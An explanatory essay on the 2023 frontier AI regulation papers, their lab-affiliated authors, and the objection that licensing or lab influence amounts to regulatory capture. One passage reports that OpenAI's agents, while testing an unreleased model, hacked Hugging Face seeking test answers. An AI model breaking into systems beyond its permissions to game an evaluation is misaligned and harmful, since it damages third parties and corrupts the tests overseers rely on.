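# Frontier AI regulation proposals co-written by lab staff, and the regulatory capture objection

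## The 2023 papers, their authors and the meaning of regulatory capture

Frontier AI regulation means rules for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a few papers published in 2023. Their authors urged governments to require safety tests and reports from these developers, and perhaps licences. Many of those authors worked for the developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which people in the field call labs, all had staff among the authors or advisers.

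Lab staff's role in writing the proposals drew an accusation of regulatory capture, which roughly means that an industry shapes public policy to its own advantage. Some critics expected the labs to push for strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, while others expected rules too weak to restrain anybody. Both objections start from who wrote the papers, which is easy to get wrong.

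### Who wrote the papers

The dispute centres on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which argues for government oversight of "frontier AI models". It defines these as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and others can then adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and evading human control. OpenAI posted the paper on its website on 6 July 2023.

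"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" has 24 authors. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list OpenAI as an affiliation. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho list Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz lists Microsoft, and Sara Hooker lists Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Two more are from the law firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld. The remaining 14 list universities, think tanks and non-profits, including Harvard, the University of Toronto, the Brookings Institution and the Center for a New American Security. The largest group among these 14 is four people from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy.

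A third of the authors list a company that develops AI. OpenAI had three, four or five people on the paper, depending on whether one counts Hadfield and Yonadav Shavit. Hadfield was a professor at the University of Toronto, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a later paper that she co-wrote, discloses that she was a senior policy adviser at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. Shavit lists only Harvard, but a note adds that he did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

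A headcount also hides differences in how much each author contributed. The paper's notes list six people as having made a significant contribution. Of these, only Markus Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe are credited with writing and research, and Leung and O'Keefe worked at OpenAI. Barnhart, of Google DeepMind, is credited with editing, convening and detailed input, as are Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone. Three of the six therefore came from labs. The other 18 authors could be listed for as little as attending a workshop on a draft.

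According to a disclaimer after the author list, the group was so large that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer. So nobody can fairly quote the paper as the policy position of OpenAI or Google, or cite it as proof that either company would support such a law once a legislature proposed one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI under the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager wrote that lab authors bring special expertise and that their presence naturally raises the worry of bias toward companies. They called this suspicion "healthy."

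No Anthropic employee is an author of the July paper, so accounts in which all three labs jointly wrote the licensing proposal are mistaken. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is among 35 people whom the authors thank for feedback, and a footnote quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how some of a model's abilities are discovered only after wide release.

Clark did co-write a paper published two months earlier. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or weapons design, and for the tendency to use them harmfully. "Extreme" meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. The third paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*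 (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came out in July and sketched four kinds of international body, from an expert commission modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to a joint safety research project.

| Paper | Month (2023) | Authors | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May | 21 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
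| Ho and colleagues | July | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The table uses the affiliations printed in each paper. Hadfield is one of OpenAI's four in the middle row, but the bottom row's figure excludes her because the paper by Ho and colleagues lists her as an independent contractor.

The May paper was much more of a lab product than the one that drew the controversy, with 13 of its 21 authors working at one of the three labs. In it, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that policymakers mandate external audits for highly capable general-purpose systems, and that regulation make clear that developers should not deploy models posing extreme risks. They also wrote that in a mature regime a developer might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator before going ahead with a risky training run. Ho and colleagues were more tentative, but their list of possible international functions included issuing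 certifications or licences and controlling inputs such as computing power.

Seven of the July paper's 24 authors had also worked on the May paper, and Lewis Ho co-wrote all three papers.

### What the July paper proposed

At the time, many existing and proposed AI rules applied to specific uses of AI. A hospital or police force that used AI, for example, would face requirements because medicine and policing carry high stakes. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this approach leaves a gap for general-purpose models, and gave three reasons.

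Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning during training, or even after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to tools. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep finding prompts that get around them. Models also spread, as when Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023 and users posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites within a week, against the terms of access. If all this is right, a rule that applies only once a model is in use comes too late, and government has to look at development, release and what happens afterwards.

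From there the authors derived three "building blocks" for a regulatory regime.

Governments would support a continuing process to write safety standards, with AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives taking part. The paper's starting list includes risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outside experts. Developers, together with civil society and academia, would pilot safety practices, which could grow into recognised standards and eventually form the basis of legal requirements. What a lab does voluntarily may therefore become the template for what the law demands of everyone a few years later. Later arguments about capture depend on this route from practice to law.

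Regulatory visibility means knowing who is training which models, and how. Without it, a regulator will regulate the wrong things. The paper's proposals range from a voluntary disclosure framework to mandatory reporting, audits by the regulator or third parties, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The paper also warns that a government office holding sensitive details about frontier models would be a target for theft, so it should collect only what it needs.

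**Compliance.** Here the paper has a sort of ladder, with each rung stricter than the one below.

Under the weakest option, companies certify themselves against voluntary standards, perhaps with an industry body or third party checking their compliance. The authors thought this would be useful for building expertise and organisations, but probably not enough by itself for frontier models.

The next level up is a supervisory authority, a public body with the power to punish companies that break the rules. It could publish their names, fine them and, in egregious cases, bar them from the market. The paper's example of an egregious offender is a company that repeatedly releases models that greatly help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars of damage, and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator. Most of the precedents for these penalties come from financial regulation. American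 and European regulators publish their sanctions for insider trading, for example, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors of listed companies. An AI supervisor would also need powers to demand information, inspect sites and order audits.

The strictest option is licensing, which requires a developer to show that it meets the standards before it acts, whereas fines come after an offence.

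### How conditional the licensing passage is

Anderljung and colleagues described two points at which a government might require a licence. One is deployment, where a developer would need permission to release a new frontier model widely and would keep that permission only while complying with the safety standards. Drug regulation works like this, since a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing.

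Regulators could also require a licence for development, before or during training. The argument is that a model can do damage before any formal release. It could be stolen, and companies blur the line between development and deployment by testing models with outside workers and using them internally. Developers may also keep some models for their own research and never sell them. A development licence could require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The authors conceded that requiring permission at this stage is less common in other industries, but offered two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government and submit to inspections.

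The authors wrote that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence points to potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Applying it to the AI systems of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk, but it might become appropriate if models began to pose risks to public safety above a high threshold. Even then, they argued, the requirements should not weigh too heavily on new entrants, and government could subsidise smaller organisations to limit their costs. They thought governments could immediately encourage standards and consider gathering more information. They warned that premature rules might be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, and that a regulator without enough expertise of its own would be open to capture.

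Anderljung, Schuett and Trager include among their unresolved questions whether a licensing regime would be "both warranted and feasible right now".

The paper did not demand immediate licences, but its conditions for introducing them were less remote than they may sound. The authors advised regulators to assume that the next generation of models could have capabilities dangerous enough to warrant regulation, and concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action. A reader in July 2023 could reasonably have expected licensing within one or two model generations if evidence of danger emerged.

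A binding rule needs a sharper boundary than "could be dangerous", but the authors disagreed about how to define frontier AI and did not settle on one. One option in their appendix was a compute threshold. A rule would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for instance 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. By the estimates the authors cited, that was perhaps more than any model had used up to then. They considered the threshold's link to spending an advantage: because computation is expensive, a developer above the line would tend to be rich enough to afford compliance. The three-author summary estimated that a frontier model required upwards of hundreds of millions of dollars in computation, and inferred that the rules would probably apply to only a handful of well-resourced companies.

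Several authors worked for companies in that handful. This can be seen as reassuring, since the labs' staff were proposing burdens for their own firms and few others. It can also be seen as the problem itself, since any company that wants to join the handful later must first satisfy a regulator that the handful helped to design.

Licensing had support from outside the labs. The paper quotes Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing regime. It also cites American polls in which 52 percent of respondents in January 2022, and 70 percent in a later April survey, backed some form of prior approval.

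### What counts as capture

People often use "regulatory capture" to mean that companies had a hand in a policy. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defined capture in a similar way as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, any government that adopts any part of the July paper because lab employees argued for it well has been captured, and there is little left to discuss.

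A narrower definition is more useful for judging the 2023 proposals. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a bad AI law passed without any company's help is a policy failure but not capture. A rule that companies lobbied hard for is not capture if it serves the public well, and neither is a rule that happens to enrich the industry when no company sought it.

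Wei and colleagues insist on this because they think some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable. Companies know things about their technology that regulators need to know, and a definition of capture that included every contact between them would make competent regulation look corrupt.

A drawback of the narrower definition is that somebody has to say what the public interest is. Writers on capture cite some fairly uncontroversial examples of outcomes against it, such as catastrophic accidents, financial downturns and monopolies. There is less agreement in AI policy. In 17 interviews with policy experts, Wei and colleagues found 14 different goals for regulation. Two people may agree on every fact about a licensing law and still disagree about whether it is captured, because one cares most about preventing a disaster and the other about keeping the market open.

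Applied to the papers of 2023, the test gives a partial answer. Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms of influence, and one of them, agenda-setting, covers companies that frame a regulatory problem in ways that favour them. A paper that proposes which models a regulator should worry about, and what it might do about them, is at least a candidate. Whether the framing did favour the labs is a matter for argument. The other half of the test cannot be met by an author list at all, since a white paper is not a policy. It takes a law, a decision about enforcement, or the absence of either, and then evidence that the labs' influence produced it. Wei and colleagues themselves cautioned in 2024 against declaring American AI policy already captured while the debate was still going on. (The field's small size shows here as well: they thank Anderljung for feedback, and Wei was affiliated with RAND, whose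 head had called for licensing.)

The outcomes that could count as capture fall into two main kinds, and they pull in opposite directions.

*Entry-barrier capture* is the older idea, going back to the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 described industries that obtain regulation for their own benefit. An established firm supports demanding rules because it can meet them and a newcomer cannot. In their introduction to a volume of essays on capture, Carpenter and Moss (2014) report that critics see state power as a weapon a firm uses to block others from entering or succeeding. Licensing is the textbook way to do this. According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI who speak of capture mean only this kind.

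In *corrosive capture*, by contrast, the industry wants less regulation and gets it, through weak requirements, lax enforcement or no law at all. The term comes from political scientist Daniel Carpenter's chapter on the US Food and Drug Administration in the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Corrosive capture doesn't require keeping competitors out, and incumbents and newcomers may both want less regulation.

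The two kinds of capture predict different conduct from the labs. If entry-barrier capture was the danger in 2023, one would expect the labs to keep pressing for strict rules and to be content when those rules passed. If it was corrosive capture, one would expect them to support regulation in general in public, then oppose particular bills or try to weaken them. A regime could also suffer from both. For example, a start-up might find it very hard to get a licence, while the regulator, short of staff and reliant on the big labs for information, never revokes one.

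Capture also comes in degrees. In the conclusion to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter call it "strong" when regulation does the public net harm, and "weak" when special interests have made regulation less useful than it could have been but still better than nothing. They suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. On this view, it is unsurprising that lab employees probably shaped a proposal in their employers' favour at some point. The harder question about a licensing law is whether the public would be safer or better off with the law, as shaped by the labs' influence, than with no such law. If so, the sensible response to weak capture is to repair the law, but if it would mainly shelter a few companies from competition, repealing it may be better.

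## The objection that licensing would protect the leading labs

In May 2023, about seven weeks before the July paper, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked Congress for a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, this drew more headlines than any other technology executive's embrace of regulation. Critics found it suspicious that a market leader wanted licensing. They expected strong capture and could cite half a century of economics in support.

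### Why a firm might want a rule that costs it money

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) starts from the fact that the state can forbid people to compete, which no company can do alone. Stigler argued that an industry with enough political influence will try to use that power, and that control over the entry of new rivals is among the main things it will ask for.

Voters seldom stop rules that benefit a few firms at the public's expense, because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule earns five firms $200 million each and costs 300 million consumers $4 each. Consumers lose $1.2 billion in total, more than the $1 billion the firms gain. But every firm will pay for lobbyists, and hardly any consumers will write a letter about losing $4.

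In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts competitors more. Suppose the rule adds *c* dollars to the firm's cost per unit, and the market price rises by *p* dollars as weaker rivals cut back or leave. If the firm keeps selling the same quantity, it gains whenever *p* is larger than *c*. Stigler's theory can therefore still apply to licences and audits, even though they also burden the firms that ask for them.

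Costs that are the same for every company are especially useful for protecting the leading labs. If a yearly audit costs $5 million (an invented figure), a lab with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this advantage in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. In remarks quoted in Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), he said that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one just getting started might struggle.

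Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules gain political support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and which gave bootleggers a day each week without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for a law that also enriched the bootleggers, and the two groups never had to meet. Critics of the July paper can therefore grant that its safety researchers were sincere, since on Yandle's account sincere advocates help self-serving rules get passed.

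Leading labs could gain a further advantage by influencing the licence requirements. A critic of licensure in Reason (2023) argued that large companies can do this as well as spend heavily on dealing with the bureaucracy. *Law Proofing the Future* describes dominant firms promoting their own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different technology will find them hard to copy. The July paper's route from voluntary practice to legal requirement gives dominant firms a chance to do this. A lab that already employs a team to run a particular set of tests pays little extra when the law requires them.

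### Howard's reply to the July paper

Four days after OpenAI posted the paper, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching and research group fast.ai, published a long reply on the group's website. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that licensing would concentrate power so severely that it could destroy the society it was meant to protect.

His first premise is that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself. Such a model is a tool like a computer or a pen, and no manufacturer can build a computer that can't be used to write blackmail letters. If a regulator still insists on an assurance that people will not misuse a model, the developer can give it only by withholding the model itself and offering access through a narrow, controlled service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

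The public can then use the model only through the service, while the lab's staff have direct access to it. They can retrain it, study its internal workings, alter its weights, and use it to build a successor faster than outsiders could. If AI becomes as powerful as some of its developers predict, this access would give a few companies an advantage over everybody else, including the governments trying to supervise them.

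Howard expected that, under the restrictions, anyone who wanted power would want the model weights, and that some people would steal them by bribery, blackmail or hacking. Large companies and most governments could instead train their own models, which he thought might cost about $100 million. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the labs or in the government departments making the decisions. On his argument, the restrictions would therefore bind everyone except the rich and the unscrupulous.

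A licence for development makes this worse, because a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as those the leaders already have. The licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology on the planet. Howard called it potentially the most powerful group in the world, and that power would give companies a strong reason to try to capture it.

He then considered two futures. In one, AI's capabilities level off, and the July proposals turn out to be unnecessary and perhaps lead to some capture of a valuable market. "That would be a shame, but we can live with it," he wrote. He was more worried about a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. His argument therefore gets stronger the more the July authors are right about where AI is heading, which makes it hard to reconcile with the complaint, common among other critics, that the labs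 exaggerate the danger.

Howard proposed regulating the use of AI instead of its development. People who do harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass safety checks first. He also favoured open models, whose weights anyone can download, because he thought most people would use them to create and protect.

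The step from "nobody can guarantee safety" to "nobody may have the model" is weaker than he makes it look, because a regulator can ask for less than a guarantee. It could, for instance, require developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons and restrict only the models that fail, which would leave most open models unrestricted. Anderljung and colleagues invited his reading when they wrote of ensuring that frontier models serve the public interest, but the standards they listed were mostly risk assessments and outside scrutiny.

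Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model when its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they believed they would find some of the answers to the test. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts the episode, though its author opposes the regulation that Anthropic's chief executive has sought. One can reply that running a test counts as use, and that liability for the break-in would apply in any case. But a rule that applies only once a product reaches customers would have come too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned of this problem in arguing for oversight of development.

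Neither criticism refutes his central point about permission. The subsidies suggested in the July paper might cover the cost of an application, but they would not stop a captured board from rejecting it.

Two computer scientists at Princeton had attacked licensing a month earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, were answering people who wanted to treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, with only approved organisations allowed to build it. Their subtitle was "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents". Howard lists the five risks they saw in a world where a handful of companies build the leading models:

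- Security suffers when everyone depends on the same few systems, because they also share the same flaws.
- Outcomes become uniform. If most employers screened applicants with one model, for example, it could shut the same person out everywhere.
- The companies define the boundaries of acceptable speech.
- They influence people's attitudes and opinions.
- They capture their regulator.

The first four would arise even if no company ever lobbied the licensing board. If an honest regulator approved only three developers, the public would still depend on those three, so making the board incorruptible would address only a small part of this objection.

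The claims that licensing is unenforceable and that it shuts out competition are in some tension. Howard, too, thought that people could evade limits on computing power by pooling their home computers over the internet, and a rule that anybody can evade would not protect incumbents. Both claims can be true only if law-abiding start-ups obey while thieves, foreign governments and hobbyists do not. That is possible, but in 2023 neither essay had evidence about who would comply.

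### Accusers with interests of their own

The best-known accusations of 2023 came from people in the AI business. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's theory to AI in an essay that June, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open models. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving away its own models.

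PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes his later claim that members of the Biden administration told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that he should not fund start-ups. If accurate, this would be much better evidence than anything in the July paper that regulation was meant to protect large companies by keeping new ones out. However, it rests on his own recollection, and he said he was paraphrasing part of it.

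In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for harmful laws. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and finances start-ups. Around the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

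Meta, LeCun's employer, could afford any audit or licence that OpenAI could, so the cost of compliance can hardly have been its main concern. But Meta published its models' weights, and a company cannot recall published weights or monitor how people use them. A licence that required such control would favour companies selling access to closed models, however rich the open developer was. The 2023 dispute was therefore partly between large companies with different business models.

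Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, offered himself as a counterexample to Ng, pointing out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Commercial interest cannot explain his alarm, though it might explain why companies found it useful.

### The charges against Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI and crypto "czar", accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* links the accusation to the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark replied that simple rules, with thresholds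 to protect start-ups, could benefit the whole industry.

The older theory of regulatory capture fits this case only loosely. A transparency law does not bar companies from the market the way a refused licence does, and a start-up below the threshold has no duties under it. Sacks's charge is more plausible as a prediction that modest state laws will multiply or become more burdensome.

By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal closer to licensing, for a body that would test models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval and that China would win. This complaint about delay differs from the one about exclusion, because the leading labs would have to wait too.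 Delay would help them only if their existing products stayed on sale while a rival's first one waited for approval.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", Sacks replied to him and Altman in a long post on X, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told them to go ahead and slow down, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and needed nobody's permission. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that "supersedes product liability". He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator they favoured. If they refused to slow down without their preferred rules, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

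Sacks had left the czar's post in March but still chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He preferred product liability and market pressure. A company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims, and customers already punish models that behave unpredictably.

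Sacks's test of sincerity leaves out the reason a company might want a binding rule. A lab that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei wanted regulation to cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Still, Anthropic later did part of what Sacks had asked. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The same article describes a legislative proposal that Amodei published on 30 November, under which companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even when they follow the new rules. On that point, at least, the proposal does not match Sacks's description. But it would let government block models it judged unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers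 Warn* notes, so the fear of gatekeeping still has some basis.

The antitrust charge deserves more attention than it usually gets. Another September column in Townhall, by Erick Erickson, quotes Amodei's view that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between companies about their pace. This is milder than suspending antitrust law. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told American antitrust agencies in 2026 that the test for any collaboration between competitors is whether it harms consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing safety test results need not do either, but agreeing to release better models more slowly looks a lot like restricting output.

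Private cartels often collapse because each member gains by cheating, and government enforcement would remove that weakness. A safety agreement would need enforcement for the same reason. Economists who fear a cartel and researchers who fear a race can agree on how such an arrangement works, but they disagree about whether the slower pace prevents enough harm to justify the loss of competition.

Erickson also argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* had made the same case in May, against an article by two former White House officials who wanted Congress to mandate independent audits. One of the two advised Anthropic. The Dossier's writer argued that a team of seven engineers in Miami or Austin could not bear the compliance costs that Anthropic, OpenAI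 and Google could.

Salop and Scheffman's reasoning supports this only if the seven engineers have to pay. Erickson writes that if approval depends on model size, Anthropic "clears the threshold and startups do not", as though the threshold were a hurdle. Under the compute threshold in the July paper, a company below the line is exempt. The burden would fall on a challenger at the moment it grew large enough to threaten the leaders, which is a narrower problem than the one he describes, though possibly a serious one. (Erickson adds that he asked Anthropic's own model, Claude, to pull the threads together, and that it wrote nearly all of the column. Its conclusion is not independent testimony against the company.)

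### From who gains to whether the rule is bad

Many of these columns move directly from the claim that the proposers would profit to the conclusion that the proposal is bad. The American Conservative's writer asks who benefits, allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, and concludes that his plan would produce a cartel. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), written after Anthropic had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, tells readers that however cynical they are, they are not cynical enough.

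A stake of that size is a good reason to discount what a company's staff say when nobody else can check it. Anyone could confirm some parts of the July paper, such as its account of the LLaMA leak. But outsiders in 2023 had little means of seeing what the labs were about to train, so a legislator who suspected the labs would have been right to want a second opinion on the paper's warning about the next generation of models.

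Discounting a lab's support for a rule does not make that support evidence against the rule. As Goble (2026) writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, "A real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist." How much a legislator can learn from a lab's support for a bill depends on how much likelier the lab is to support a good bill than a bad one. If it would back either, because both hold off competitors, the legislator learns nothing from its support. That support would count against the bill only if labs were likelier to back bad bills than good ones. Stigler's theory gives some reason to suspect this, since an incumbent choosing among several designs will tend to prefer the one that hurts its rivals. Evidence of this would be in the bill's details, such as who sits on the licensing board and whether open models remain lawful.

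The accusers also have an interest in the outcome, so the same discount applies to their claims. Andreessen and Ng finance start-ups, LeCun worked for a company that published its models, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Disqualifying everyone with an interest would exclude most of the prominent speakers on both sides.

Academics who judged the designs on their merits were more critical of licensing than of audits. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether government could approve frontier models as it approves drugs. They found several reasons to think that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would suit AI poorly. For example, the regulated product is hard to define, and some risks are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. Neither problem depends on who proposed the idea. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* endorses third-party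 audits under government oversight, because they would let officials verify companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. It also raises concerns about creating a single regulator for all of AI.

How much a licence would protect the leading labs also depends on how many competitors they would face without one. When training is as expensive as it already was in 2023, a market may shrink to a few producers even without regulation. If AI is a duopoly, as Sacks says, it became one in a country that required no licence to train a model, so licensing could prolong the duopoly but did not create it. A Townhall columnist who admires Sacks, and reproduces his post, calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, in which case licensing could eliminate more competition.

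People who distrust the labs can still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that the industry welcomes regulation only when it has designed the rules itself. The column cites, among other evidence, an interview in which Altman argued for a "lighter touch" three years after asking Congress for a licensing agency.

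## The objection that lab influence produces weak rules

Altman's shift from supporting a licensing agency to supporting a "lighter touch" is hard to explain if labs want strict rules to keep rivals out. Critics who expect corrosive capture, in which industry influence weakens regulation, can explain it more easily. On their view, the papers of 2023 could help the companies even if no government adopted the proposals, because the papers moved the debate to subjects the labs knew best.

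### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Much of the evidence comes from the interview study by Wei and colleagues. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who worked on AI policy. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, and the others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Most were in the United States, with four interviews in Europe. Wei did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

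He showed the interviewees a list of 15 mechanisms through which an industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI. The interviewees mentioned four mechanisms most often.

| Mechanism | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Frame the problem, or set priorities, in ways that favour them |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, meet officials privately, speak at hearings and events |
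| Academic capture | 10 | Influence researchers, who may then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Share, withhold or distort information selectively |

The experts interviewed worried much more about persuasion than about donations and gifts, which only four thought important. The status of technology executives and influence over the media came up in seven interviews each. One interviewee mentioned procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee.

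Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of its developer, and a return to self-regulation. One European researcher pointed to attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Others feared rules that pursue one goal, such as safety, and neglect another. Interviewees mentioned enforcement less, since there was hardly any AI law to enforce. But one from the foundation recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and said that technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening.

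Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. A think-tank executive doubted that the labs were trying to build a regulatory moat, because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. An economist said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The published findings include no comments from interviewees about licences.

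The executive's reason no longer applies, because Anthropic now earns billions of dollars a year from its models. The economist's reason holds up better, but it treats regulation only as an expense. A licensing board could also refuse permission to a challenger that can pay for a billion-dollar training run.

The sample may also have made entry barriers look like a minor concern. None of the interviewees was a start-up founder or an investor, the people most likely to complain about such barriers. Wei chose the interviewees through lists of experts, searches and referrals, and a printed list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The study is good evidence of what worried one professional community in early 2024, but much weaker evidence that the worry had come true. Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured.

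### What a hundred news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) urged policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, based partly on research into the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries. Two team members then read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they found, 249 instances in all.

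Attempts to shape knowledge and public debate were the most common category. They include exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms, complaining of unfair treatment, and governments repeating the industry's framing. The next most common category was "elusion of law", meaning violations or self-serving readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The team separately recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify this, and found at least one in 49 articles. The most common was "Regulation stifles innovation", in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Both are arguments for less regulation, as one would expect if corrosive capture were the danger.

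But the counts depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around four events: the British AI summit of 2023, the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. Each Reuters headline had to contain at least one of 17 terms, which included "antitrust", "OpenAI" and "Google" but not "Anthropic". Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones. A gap that large probably reflects what the researchers chose to share and Reuters chose to report more than how much lobbying took place.

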